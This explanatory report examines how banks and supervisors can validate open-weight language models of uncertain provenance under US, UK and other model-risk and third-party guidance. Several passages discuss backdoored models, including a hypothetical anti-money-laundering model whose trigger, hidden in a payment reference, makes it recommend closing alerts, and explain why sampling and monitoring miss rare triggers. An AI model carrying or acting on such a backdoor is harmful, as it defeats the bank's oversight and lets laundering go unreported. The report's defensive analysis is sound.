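# How Financial Supervisors Can Validate Open-Weight Language Models of Uncertain Provenance

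## Open-weight models in banks and what is unknown about them

An open-weight model is a language model whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download and run. Banks like these models because they are cheap, engineers can adapt them to narrow tasks, and customer data can stay on servers the bank controls. But the download usually comes without the data or code used in training, and sometimes without a reliable account of who trained the model. Supervisors, the public authorities that oversee financial firms, expect a bank to understand the models behind its decisions. It is unclear how far a bank can do that when a model has uncertain provenance, meaning the record of who made it, which earlier models and data they used, and what anyone has done to it since.

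*Two Loops* (U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, 2026) uses the term "open models" for everything from fully open-source releases, which include code, training data and weights, to open-weight ones. Most of the models that firms download are at the open-weight end of this range. Hall notes in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that people often call such models "open source", although their developers don't usually release the training data or code.

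### What a bank downloads

A downloaded model is a folder of files. The largest hold the weights, billions of numbers that the developer set during training. The software combines them with the input to produce each next word. A model with 30 billion weights, at two bytes each, fills about 60 gigabytes. A much smaller file, the tokenizer, is used to split text into pieces and give each piece a number. A configuration file records the shape of the network and often some default settings, such as how to lay out a conversation. Some models need their own code, which the bank's machines must run to load them. There may also be an adapter, a small file of extra weights that changes the model's behaviour when the bank loads the two together.

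A bank can examine an open-weight model more closely than a customer of a closed model can. Its staff can run as many tests as they like, inspect the intermediate calculations and keep the exact file they tested. But no line in the file corresponds to a rule like "close alerts under $5,000", and reading every number in it wouldn't show them how the model would treat an untested input.

### How the model gets there

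The simplest way for a firm to obtain an open-weight model is to download it from the developer. Hugging Face, which runs a large public repository of models, did this in July 2026 after a break-in. According to PYMNTS's *Banks Bet on Open AI After OpenAI's Own Hack* (2026), Hugging Face's security team analysed the attack on its own hardware with GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. A firm that does this at least knows who developed its model, even if it knows little about the training data.

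Repositories also carry derivatives, which are models made from a base model by further training, merging or compression. The maker may be known only by a username. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) points out that open-weight models often pass through many stages of modification and redistribution, across several jurisdictions, and that a long chain makes it easier for a single participant to slip in harmful behaviour. Anonymous modification is routine, and the paper counts thousands of open-weight text models that people have retrained specifically to disable safeguards.

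A bank can also rent access to a copy that a cloud company runs, but then it depends on that company to know which model file is in use. Or the model may come inside a product that doesn't name it. Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding platform, built its flagship Composer 2 model on a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), this became public only after an independent developer identified the base model. A bank that buys a fraud-screening tool could easily be just as unaware of which model the tool uses. Hodge (2026) reports in *Fears grow over companies’ use of cheaper, potentially dangerous Chinese AI* that regulators already worry about this kind of unwitting exposure.

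### Three unknowns

However the bank obtains the model, it is likely to lack three kinds of information about it, and each gap calls for different work.

The bank doesn't know whether the model has behaviour that appears only on a particular input. If someone trained that behaviour in, it is a backdoor, and the word, phrase, topic or circumstance that sets it off is the trigger. Without the trigger the model acts normally, so a good test result doesn't rule out a backdoor.

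The bank also does not know what data the model was trained on. Even if nobody has tampered with that data, it may overlap with the validators' tests. If the test cases come from public court records that were also in the training data, the model will score too well because it has in effect seen the answers. Someone may also have poisoned the training data by deliberately adding harmful examples, and the bank has no records in which to look for them.

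The remaining unknown is how a model will change after it is approved. Open weights have an advantage here, because a downloaded file stays the same until someone alters it, and the bank can keep using it whatever the developer does later. But the bank usually does alter it. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, changes the weights, and Casper and colleagues cite studies in which even benign fine-tuning brought out harmful behaviour. The bank also doesn't receive corrections automatically. When outside evaluators found an April 2025 update of OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, the company went back to the previous version. It couldn't do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month, because a developer can stop new downloads of a faulty model but can't roll back existing copies, as the UK AI Security Institute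 notes in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*.

### Backdoors, inherited biases and defects

A backdoor, strictly defined, is unwelcome behaviour that someone deliberately put into a model, though people often use the word for almost any unwelcome behaviour in a model from a source they distrust. An inherited bias is a consistent lean that the model picked up from its data or its developer's choices, without anyone planning to exploit it. An ordinary defect is a failure such as misreading amounts that use a comma for the decimal point. CNAS (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, argues that Chinese models can carry both ideology and security weaknesses into foreign systems "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger", which counts as inheritance under these definitions.

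In real cases, it is harder to tell a backdoor from a bias. Independent researchers found that some Chinese models write less secure code when a prompt mentions politically sensitive topics, according to a House report that the news site Bot Mutiny summarised in *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). This could equally be a planted trigger or a side effect of training a model to avoid certain subjects, if that training also disturbs its other work when those subjects come up. The outputs alone can't show which. The difference matters to a bank because whoever plants a backdoor knows the trigger and can choose when to use it, whereas nobody knows in advance how to set off an unintended bias. But an outsider who discovers the bias can exploit it too. So a validator probably does best to leave intent aside at first and test whether the model's answers change with some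 feature of the input that ought to be irrelevant.

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have publicly demonstrated a deliberate backdoor in a model released by a major developer. Researchers have planted backdoors in their own models to study them, so such backdoors are possible. The better the searches for them have been, the more reassuring the lack of a public case is.

### How much banks use these models

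No supervisor seems to have published a count of the open-weight models that banks run, and there is little evidence specific to finance. The clearest statement comes from Goldman Sachs's chief information officer, Marco Argenti, who told Mills (2026), in *Goldman AI chief*, that the bank has experimented with several American open models, uses some for commercial workloads, and relies "mostly or exclusively" on US-based ones for its open-model use. Argenti would not rule out Chinese models. The proposed safeguard is to assume that any model may already be compromised and to protect it with layers of testing and certification, secure computing environments, tight limits on what AI agents may do, and controlled access to data. PYMNTS reports that Capital One is a founding member of an alliance that builds open-source AI security tools, though membership doesn't show what the bank itself runs.

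British surveys cover more firms but include less about open-weight models. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 75% of firms used AI. Foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that include language models, made up 17% of uses, and third parties supplied a third of all uses. The fourth survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), found third-party AI in 53% of high-materiality systems, according to Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026). The two third-party shares have different denominators, so they do not show a trend. "Third-party" also covers both closed services that banks rent and weights that they download.

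Evidence of use outside finance is mixed. Seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese and open-weight in August 2026, according to a Mozilla report that Hall cites. But *KI-Modelle aus China?* (IT Finanzmagazin, 2026) reports that only 2% of German companies use DeepSeek's models and 1% use Alibaba's Qwen. These findings could both be right. OpenRouter ranks models by the volume of text they process on its marketplace, so heavy users can dominate the ranking. Companies answering a survey can count only the models they know they use, which excludes any that a vendor has built into a product without naming them.

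### The House joint report

That blind spot is a main subject of a report published on 20 November 2026 by the House Committee on Homeland Security and the House Select Committee on China. Over seven months the committees requested documents and briefings from Airbnb, Anysphere and DoorDash. They reviewed the companies' written answers and internal evaluation records, received classified briefings, and held closed-door roundtables with federal agencies, industry and academics.

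The committees' first finding is that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track. Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and had paid none of them, IANS reports, so a search of their contracts and invoices would have found nothing. A company that keeps its own inventory can track its use better. DoorDash could list 25 Chinese model families that it had approved and deployed at a cost of at least $5,000 each, and it estimated that replacing one of them, embedded in a larger system, could take six months. The committees also put the Chinese share of downloads on the leading repository at 41% over the preceding year, according to Bot Mutiny. Downloads are a poor measure of use, though, because an automated script can fetch the same model repeatedly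 without anyone deploying it.

The fifth finding bears more directly on validation. It holds that the behaviour and security properties of Chinese models "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". The result on insecure code fits this, since a test made up of neutral coding tasks would miss it. But it supports the claim that behaviour can depend on the topic, which is some way short of showing that anyone planned it. (Another finding concerns distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs.)

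The report also has a clear political standpoint. Both chairmen are Republicans, and the House Select Committee on China titled its press release *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). The committees had framed the subject before they gathered the evidence. In April, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2026) presented the investigation as an inquiry into the dangers of adopting Chinese models. In a letter to Anysphere, quoted by MeriTalk, the lawmakers warned of software coming to depend on models "shaped by PRC strategic objectives". According to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), the 12 recommendations include an American open-weight initiative and a bar on Chinese models in federal contract work. They also include a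 standard for recording where models come from and an "AI bill of materials", which would list the models inside a product.

The finding on tracking holds up fairly well despite all this, because it rests on what the companies themselves disclosed and on how downloading works. The three cases don't establish an adoption rate, since the committees call them "illustrative, not exhaustive" and none is a bank. The chairmen's foreword does mention financial firms, as victims of an attacker who broke into several large South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026, reportedly with a tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. Banks face that risk from other people's use of open-weight models whether or not they run any themselves. The emphasis on China may even distract validators a little, since an anonymous derivative of an American base model raises all three unknowns just as much.

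### Who checks the model

The bank validates the model by assessing whether it performs as expected, how reliable it is and where its limits lie. Validators should be independent of the people who built the model, and should have the expertise and standing to get it changed, a combination that supervisors call effective challenge. The supervisor's examiners then judge the bank's work by reading the validation file, questioning the validators and checking what the bank did about the problems they raised. Examiners seldom test the model themselves. In the United States they also lack a settled standard for judging this work, because current model risk guidance excludes generative AI. In Britain the Prudential Regulation Authority plans to explore AI in its supervisory discussions with firms, according to Financial Institutions News's *BoE and PRA respond on AI in financial services*.

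So the examiner learns about the model secondhand, and often the bank does too. *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that 24% of firms in the 2026 British survey claimed an in-depth understanding of their third-party systems, while 81% relied mainly on suppliers' assurances. These figures are rough because about 100 firms completed the survey and they were describing themselves. Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags* notes that in 2024 nearly half of the AI users surveyed reported only a "partial understanding" of what they deployed. A bank that downloads a stranger's derivative model doesn't have even a supplier's assurance, weak as that may be.

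### A hypothetical bank

In an invented but plausible case, a large US bank has software that raises an alert when a transaction might be money laundering. An analyst then closes the alert or passes it on for investigation. Most alerts turn out to be false and the work is slow, so it is an attractive job for a language model. British firms in the 2024 survey ranked anti-money laundering among the areas where AI brings the most benefit, according to Financial Reporter's *75% of financial services firms using AI*. An engineer at the bank finds a model on a public repository that does well on financial text. It is a renamed derivative whose page lists neither the base model nor the training data. The bank fine-tunes it on several years of its own closed and escalated cases, then runs it in-house to recommend which alerts to close.

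An alert contains text that customers write, such as payment references and company names, so anyone who knew of a trigger could get it to the model by making a payment. The layers of protection that Argenti recommends would do less here than against data theft, because a backdoored model would only have to answer "close", which is one of the answers the bank asked for, and wouldn't need to reach any restricted system. The analyst still makes the decision, but after hundreds of sound recommendations most people check less carefully. An alert that the bank has wrongly closed also tends to stay closed, so the mistake may never appear in the records on which the bank next trains the model.

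## What model risk guidance asks for and where language models fall outside it

Until April 2026, the validators at such a bank and the examiners who review their work would both have started from SR 11-7, a supervisory letter that the Federal Reserve issued in April 2011 on how a bank should build, test and oversee its models. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the same guidance, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017. The guidance was a response to the financial crisis. According to an American Banker opinion piece, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, banks had trusted risk and valuation models that understated how far losses would move together in a crash, and too few independent people had challenged those models.

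On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also cited as SR 26-2, the number of the Fed's letter, or as OCC Bulletin 2026-13. The new guidance keeps much of the old, including effective challenge and a three-part account of validation. The agencies also withdrew a 2021 statement on how model risk principles apply to anti-money-laundering systems, which an examiner looking at the alert model would probably have consulted first. The OCC also rescinded its examiners' handbook booklet on model risk and a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring models, both listed in its *Model Risk Management* (2026).

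### What SR 26-2 covers

The agencies define a model as a "complex quantitative method, system, or approach" that uses theories from statistics, economics or finance to turn input data into quantitative estimates. They exclude simple spreadsheet arithmetic, and rule-based software that doesn't use such theories. A credit scorecard clearly qualifies because it uses facts about a borrower to estimate the probability of default. A language model that writes "close this alert, the payments match the customer's payroll" is harder to classify because its output is a sentence.

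Footnote 3 removes most of the doubt by placing generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions through other software, out of scope as "novel and rapidly evolving." The agencies add that a bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide its choice of controls for any tool the guidance doesn't cover. So the bank still has to govern the alert model, but the agencies don't tell it how. The principles still apply to AI that is neither generative nor agentic.

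The agencies don't define generative AI in the guidance, and open weights make it easy to change whether a model appears to count as generative. An engineer can have the alert model write its recommendation as text, or replace its final layer with one that returns a single score between 0 and 1, which is a common way to build a classifier. The second version produces a quantitative estimate and no text, so the bank could reasonably treat it as an ordinary model within SR 26-2. Both versions use nearly all the same downloaded weights, with the same uncertainty about who trained them.

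The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets. It may also be relevant to a smaller bank that has unusually many or complex models, or that does business community banks traditionally don't.

The guidance also has little force. Non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", so an examiner can't fault a bank just for departing from it. A footnote preserves the agencies' power to act on violations of law, and on unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. This matters a lot for the alert model, because American banks have a legal duty to report suspicious activity. An examiner who found that the model had caused a bank to miss reportable cases would have grounds to act. It is less clear what an examiner could do if a bank had skipped a sensible test but, as far as anyone knew, hadn't missed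 any reportable cases.

When the agencies issued SR 26-2, they said they would publish a request for information on model risk and banks' use of AI "in the near future". The request was still only a plan in June 2026, according to The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, and there is no sign that the agencies had issued it by early December. It would not have created any duties, since agencies use such requests to collect views before deciding whether to write rules. *SR 11-7 Just Wrote Itself Out of the GenAI Conversation* (2026), from FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, presented the exclusion as an opportunity for the industry to comment, which looks optimistic seven months later. The OCC has given its examiners a separate AI framework, *Super Intelligence* (2026), which they can use when judging a bank's generative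 systems.

### Conceptual soundness

Banks are still using their existing frameworks to guide their use of AI, according to the Fed's vice chair for supervision (Bowman, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System*). So despite footnote 3 of SR 26-2, a validator who gets the alert model will probably begin with the three parts of validation in that guidance, which are conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring.

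Conceptual soundness concerns whether the model's design makes sense. A simple credit model might calculate the probability of default, p, as

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

where each x is a fact about the borrower, such as the ratio of debt to income or the number of missed payments, and each b is a weight that the developer has estimated from past loans. The validator asks why the developer chose these facts and left out others, whether the past loans include a recession, and which alternative designs the developer tried. Some errors are visible in the formula. If the weight on missed payments is negative, the model treats a borrower who misses payments as safer, and the validator can send it back before running a single test.

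The alert model has billions of weights, and none of them represents a variable such as missed payments. The validator can review how the bank's engineers chose the old cases for fine-tuning, who labelled them, and whether the labels were consistent. SR 26-2 describes this part of validation as a critical look at the "quality and extent of developmental evidence", but a renamed derivative from a public repository comes with almost no evidence of how it was developed before the bank downloaded it.

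The agencies do accept that for some models it may be more practical to measure interpretability, meaning how far a person can trace an output to its causes, or to benchmark the model against others. Open weights make both easier. The validator can delete one phrase at a time from an alert and record how the recommendation changes. The validator can also easily run an unrelated model on the same alerts and study the cases where the two recommendations differ.

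These substitutes are useful but weaker than what they replace. The credit model's formula applies to every borrower, including ones the validator never thought of, while deleting phrases from 500 alerts explains only how the model treated those 500. The comparison model might also share an ancestor with the first one, which would make their agreement weaker evidence. The guidance relies on somebody having made the design choices for reasons, written the reasons down, and been able to predict the model's behaviour from them, and that assumption has failed here. Developers of large language models can't really make such predictions even for their own models, so better paperwork would only close part of the gap.

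### Outcomes analysis

With so little to go on about design, more of the weight falls on outcomes analysis, which compares the model's outputs with what then happened. For a credit model the usual form is a back-test. Suppose the model gave 10,000 borrowers a 2% chance of default within a year. The validator expects about 200 defaults. If defaults were independent of each other, the standard deviation would be √(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or 14, so 260 defaults would be more than four standard deviations too many and the model would be in trouble. (Defaults tend to cluster in bad years, so in practice validators allow a wider band.)

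This works because the bank eventually sees how a loan turns out, which often isn't true of an alert. When the alert model recommends escalation, an investigator examines the case and records a conclusion, but when it recommends closing and the analyst agrees, the case usually ends there. Counting errors among escalated cases would therefore include false alarms but miss the failures that matter most, which are alerts that were wrongly closed. To estimate those, the bank has to have investigators review a random sample of closed alerts without knowing what the model recommended. Even then, it is comparing the model with the investigators' judgement, which may be wrong.

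A single test result also generalises less for a language model than for a credit model. A credit model gives two borrowers with the same figures the same score, and a small change in income usually changes the score only slightly. A language model's answer may change with the spelling of a company's name or the order of two sentences, so a correct answer on one version of an alert is only moderate evidence that it will answer another version correctly. Old cases are also a weaker test because some of them may be in the model's training data.

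Outcomes analysis therefore assumes that results become known, that the cases with known results are a fair sample, and that tested cases are a good guide to untested ones. A bank can largely correct a biased sample by paying investigators to reopen closed alerts, but the third assumption is much harder to satisfy.

### Ongoing monitoring

Once a model is in use, the validator watches for signs that it no longer fits its surroundings. SR 26-2 mentions changes in products, exposures, activities, clients, data relevance and market conditions. One common measure for a credit model is the population stability index, which compares the spread of scores today with the spread when the bank approved the model:

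PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the share of applicants who fell into score band i at approval and aᵢ is the share now. If 10% of applicants were in the riskiest band and 90% elsewhere, and the split is now 25% and 75%, the index is about 0.165. By the usual rule of thumb, an index under 0.1 means the distribution is stable and one above 0.25 means it has shifted seriously, so reviewers should look more closely at this result.

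A bank can track similar figures for the alert model, such as the weekly share of alerts it recommends closing and how often analysts overrule it. The bank can also run the same test alerts every night. Because a downloaded file stays fixed, the answers should be almost identical each time if random sampling is switched off and the software and hardware stay the same. Rounding differences can occasionally change the answer in a close case, but a batch of changed answers means that somebody has altered the weights, the instructions or the system around them.

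All this depends on keeping records and reading them, which few banks seem to do. WatersTechnology's *A third of banks do not maintain logs for GenAI models* reports that a 2026 benchmarking study found only one bank, a specialist European lender, that records and reviews every prompt and output of its generative models in production. About half the banks keep logs but use them mainly for audits or after something has gone wrong. WatersTechnology's *Few banks formally evaluate GenAI human-in-the-loop controls*, on the same study, reports that only one in five formally monitors whether human review of these models works. The large international banks did better. Four of the six that answered track measures such as escalations and detected errors. Human review is the most important control for the alert model, because the analyst is the only person who checks its recommendation before a case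 is closed.

Monitoring relies on problems showing up in aggregate figures. A recession affects thousands of borrowers at once and so shifts the index, but a fault that affects a handful of alerts a month will not noticeably change the closure rate.

### Errors and attackers

The three parts differ in method, but in each the validator looks for mistakes that occur in expected use. Outcomes analysis, for example, estimates the model's average error over the mix of alerts that the bank normally receives. If a share q of those alerts contains a trigger, and the model gets every one of them wrong, the average error rises by at most q. If 20 alerts in a million contain the trigger, the average rises by no more than 0.002 percentage points, and a random sample of 5,000 alerts has only about a 10% chance of including even one of them. However, an attacker can choose which payments contain the trigger,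 and the model fails on every one of those.

Conceptual soundness has the same limitation in a less mathematical form. The validator reviews the developer's judgement, assuming that the developer wanted the model to work but may have made mistakes. Effective challenge adds independence because people who build a model tend to judge it too favourably. The agencies also mention conflicts of interest between development and validation teams, which is about as close as SR 26-2 comes to addressing bad faith. It does not address a developer who deliberately hid something, or an outsider who altered the model before the bank obtained it.

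Fraudsters learn which transactions a fraud model flags and change their habits, and banks have managed this for decades with ordinary monitoring. Monitoring works because the owner of stolen money usually complains, so the bank learns of the model's failures within weeks and retrains it. Money laundering has no such victim at the bank, so a trigger in the alert model could work for years without producing similar feedback.

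A validator can still search for planted behaviour under the guidance. SR 26-2 ties the rigour of validation to how much depends on the model, so a bank could decide that a model of unknown origin in an anti-money-laundering system needs such a search. The bank would have to take the methods from security research, because the guidance contains none.

### Guidance outside the United States

Other supervisors have mostly kept language models within the formal scope of their guidance. The Prudential Regulation Authority's statement on model risk, SS1/23, took effect in May 2024. Its definition of a model is wider than the American one because it allows qualitative output, so a system that writes recommendations can count. The statement is aimed at banks permitted to calculate their capital requirements with their own models, which leaves out many smaller firms. It includes expectations for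 models obtained from outside suppliers but does not separately address free downloads from unknown makers.

Canada's supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), published its final Guideline E-23 in September 2025, effective 1 May 2027. The guideline covers insurers as well as banks, and its definition of a model expressly includes AI and machine-learning methods. OSFI also expects institutions to be able to trace the data behind their models. This is the nearest thing to a provenance requirement in these five jurisdictions, and a bank could hardly meet it for the base model of an anonymous derivative. The bank could meet it for its own fine-tuning data, so compliance may depend on whether OSFI's examiners accept that as enough.

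The Monetary Authority of Singapore avoids the American argument over what counts as a model by treating AI risk separately from model risk. Its draft guidelines, issued for consultation in November 2025, apply to all financial institutions and explicitly cover generative AI and AI agents. Under the draft, firms would keep an inventory of their AI, rate each use by how much harm it could do, and apply controls throughout its life, including to AI from third parties.

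The Hong Kong Monetary Authority issued general principles on AI in 2019 and a circular on generative AI in August 2024. The circular focuses on customer protection, including fairness, disclosure and human oversight, so it is more relevant to a chatbot than to an internal tool that triages alerts. According to a summary that the trade publication Risk.net ran alongside *Model risk in the age of generative AI*, the industry welcomed a later paper from the authority as supportive of AI agents, though smaller banks may find its model governance difficult.

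The European Central Bank's guide to internal models has the narrowest scope because it covers only the models that banks use to calculate capital requirements. The July 2025 revision added material on machine learning, including explainability, but a language model that helps to close alerts still falls outside the guide.

So whether the alert model is in scope depends heavily on where the bank is. But none of these texts appears to explain what a validator should do when nobody can say who trained the model, and none gives a method for finding hidden behaviour. A broader scope gives an examiner a firmer basis for asking questions, but the bank would still have to work out how to answer them.

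Some convergence is possible. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, consulted in 2026 on sound practices for adopting AI, and Bowman chairs the committee responsible for the work. The American Bankers Association's *ABA Comment Letter to the Financial Stability Board* (2026) reports that its members found the draft "directionally sound". However, most of the 44 banks in the benchmarking study expect scrutiny of model risk to ease in the United States and tighten in Europe, according to Risk.net's version of the article on logs.

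### Whether the exclusion makes sense

Bowman defends footnote 3 partly by arguing that, over the years, supervisors applied SR 11-7 beyond its original purpose. Bowman also argues that new technology may need a different approach, and that guidance shouldn't stand in the way of banks that want to try it. The OCC (2026) likewise presented the change in its news release as part of an effort to reduce "unnecessary burden".

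American Banker's June 2026 opinion piece, *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argues that fully validating generative AI before deployment is nearly impossible and that a fixed framework would soon be out of date. A bank can understand how a traditional credit model behaves before using it, because the model has defined inputs and a documented method. With generative AI, vendors update the model continuously, the inputs shift, and users find applications that the developer never considered. The piece also warns that not using AI is dangerous, since a bank that spends a year validating a defensive security tool goes without its protection for that year, while attackers use AI without validating it.

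This argument works well for rented services, but much of it doesn't apply to a downloaded model. Nobody updates the alert model without the bank's knowledge, and its users can't put it to new purposes if the bank has set it up to do only one task. Alerts do change over time, but so do loan applications. The alert model is hard to validate because its makers are unknown and its behaviour is hard to predict from its design, and both would still be true if AI progress stopped. The agencies' stated reason for the exclusion, that the technology is new and changing fast, therefore fits open-weight models in narrow uses poorly.

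The critics mostly accept that SR 11-7 was a poor fit, but they object that the agencies withdrew it without replacing it. The opinion piece that recalled the 2008 crisis predicts that examiners will keep asking banks how they test generative AI and who challenges the results, but that each bank must now work out its own answer. Senior model risk executives at American banks seem to have feared something similar. When the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large banks, called for the repeal of SR 11-7 in April 2025, they disagreed because they wanted consistent supervision, according to *BPI says SR 11-7 should go; bank model risk chiefs say 'no'*. After the repeal, one such executive told Risk.net, in *Hopes, fears and 'mass confusion'*, that "nobody knows what to do". Model risk executives have an interest in rules that make their departments necessary, but they would also have to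 do the work.

Politicians have since joined the dispute. Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that state attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the banking agencies. In October the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged the agencies to drop other recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise a bank, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. Harker (2026) takes a calmer view in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, arguing that examiners already have usable tools.

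The critics have the stronger argument on open-weight models. Even an imperfect standard would give an examiner a basis for holding the bank to account, and the three parts of validation would catch many ordinary defects in the alert model. But bringing back SR 11-7 would do little about backdoors, because it had the same three parts and was also written on the assumption that developers mean well. The public debate has been about burden and clarity, and hardly anyone on either side has asked whether validation should include a search for sabotage.

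### What banks do in practice

While SR 11-7 was in force, banks disagreed about whether it applied to language models. Risk.net asked 13 banks how they treated these models and published the results on 13 April 2026, four days before the agencies replaced the guidance. Only Bank of America and Goldman Sachs validated language models by default, according to *The do-it-all machine* (Risk.net, 2026). The other 11, including Citi and JP Morgan, decided according to the level of risk. Banks differed partly because it was unclear whether an application built on a language model counts as a model. *Banks split over AI risk management* describes a related disagreement over who should be in charge, with some banks giving AI to their model risk specialists and others treating it as a firm-wide matter for senior management.

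The survey covered only thirteen banks, and "by default" doesn't indicate how thorough the validation is. Still, the survey weakens the idea that SR 26-2 ended a settled practice, because most of these banks were already deciding for themselves when the agencies excluded generative AI.

The specialists also have limited time. *Banks are automating GenAI testing, but scope varies widely* reports that almost a third of banks in the benchmarking study have partly automated the testing of generative models, in some cases by having one language model grade another's answers. Few let the grading model give final approval on its own. Automation lets a bank run far more test cases, which helps it find ordinary errors but is much less help in finding a trigger that nobody thought to test.

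A risk-based approach is sensible in principle, but it depends heavily on how the bank rates each use. Before the change, the Bank Policy Institute had asked regulators to exclude "low-risk or advisory AI tools" from automatic coverage, according to FindKnowDo's *Bank Policy Institute Says AI Oversight Requires "Calibrated Regulatory Approach"*. The alert model is advisory on paper, because it only makes recommendations and an analyst takes every decision. If analysts accept nearly all of its recommendations, however, it is closer to making the decisions. A bank that rated the model from its description alone could give it a light review and never find out how rarely analysts overrule it.

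## Third-party risk rules when there is no vendor

SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, but the guidance for American banks on the companies they depend on does not. The *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships*, which the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC issued in June 2023, describes how a bank should choose a supplier, contract with it, monitor it and eventually end the relationship. Nearly every step depends on the supplier being a company the bank can talk to.

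On 11 September 2026, the agencies and the National Credit Union Administration, which supervises credit unions, proposed a shorter replacement for the 2023 guidance. They plan to rescind the 2023 guidance once the new version is final, and they have extended the comment period to 16 December, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). The OCC's *2026 bulletins* (2026), a running list, shows no final version up to 2 December, so the 2023 guidance still applies.

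### Whether a download counts

The guidance covers any business arrangement between a bank and another entity, "by contract or otherwise", and a relationship "may exist despite a lack of a contract or remuneration". The agencies say in a footnote that they mean "business arrangement" broadly. Under that wording, a bank that downloads a model from a known developer and accepts its licence plausibly has a third-party relationship with that developer. This is harder to argue for the alert model, because an arrangement normally takes two parties who know of each other, and the person behind the username may not know the bank exists. The examples in the guidance, such as outsourced services, consultants and joint ventures, all involve someone who does something for the bank.

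A bank gains little from winning this argument because, under the guidance, the same laws apply whether it performs an activity itself or uses a third party. Winning could also leave the model unreviewed, if the model risk team excludes it because it is generative and the third-party team never hears of it because nobody bought anything. An examiner could start by asking which of the two teams is responsible for the model.

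### The five stages without a supplier

The guidance arranges its advice as a life cycle with five stages: planning, due diligence, contract negotiation, ongoing monitoring and termination.

In planning, a bank works out why it wants the relationship, what it will cost, what information the supplier would see and how it would cope if it had to move the activity elsewhere. It can do this for a downloaded model without anyone else's cooperation. But planning usually starts because somebody needs a budget or a signature, and the engineer who found the alert model needed neither, so nothing prompted the bank to plan. The bank has to add its own checkpoint, for instance by letting its servers load only models that a reviewer has registered.

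The lack of a vendor affects due diligence more. The guidance lists 14 factors to consider, from financial condition and insurance to background checks on key staff. A bank can look up some of these for a named developer, but almost none for a developer known only by a username. This could create a legal problem, because the guidance suggests checking whether the supplier or its owners are under US sanctions, and a bank can't do that without knowing who they are.

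The agencies say that when a bank can't get all the information it needs, it should document what is missing, understand the resulting risk, and consider getting other information, adding controls or using a different third party. They had in mind cases like a young company that won't allow site visits, but the passage also fits the alert model well and is probably the most useful one for an examiner. Because there is nobody to question, the other information has to come from the model file, so the bank has to test the model instead of doing due diligence on a supplier. The bank could also use a different third party, since many open-weight models have known developers. A bank that picked a model from an anonymous developer should be able to explain what it gained.

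The contract stage nearly disappears. The guidance covers 17 topics for negotiation, but a free download comes with at most a licence that the developer wrote for everyone. Common open-source licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 offer the material "as is" and disclaim liability, so the bank gets no right to audit, no notice of a security breach, no support, no service level and no indemnity. The guidance also suggests escrow agreements, which give a bank access to a supplier's source code if, say, the supplier becomes insolvent. Here the bank is better off than usual, because it already holds the weights it needs to keep running the model, although not the data and code it would need to rebuild it.

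Monitoring a supplier means following its finances, staff, audits, subcontractors and handling of incidents, and a bank can't follow any of these when the model's maker is anonymous. If the uploader deletes the model because someone has reported a backdoor in it, nobody has to tell the bank. A known developer may post a warning, but the bank will see it only if someone there checks the page where it appears. The bank can still test its own controls regularly, as the guidance recommends, and monitor the model's outputs.

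A bank can stop using the model by deleting the file, with no fee, no notice period and no customer data to recover. Replacing the model may be harder if the bank has built other systems around it, as DoorDash had when it estimated that replacing a model would take six months.

### What the proposed guidance would change

The September proposal would cut back the text that produces these blanks. According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026), the agencies would replace the life cycle with four looser components: identifying risks, overseeing them proportionately, deciding which remaining risks to accept, and governance. They would also drop the lists of factors for contracts and monitoring and the expectation that banks keep a complete inventory of third parties, although the relationships they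 suggest leaving out are low-risk, such as clerical and office support. Examiners would give weight to a bank's "reasonable judgment" about risk.

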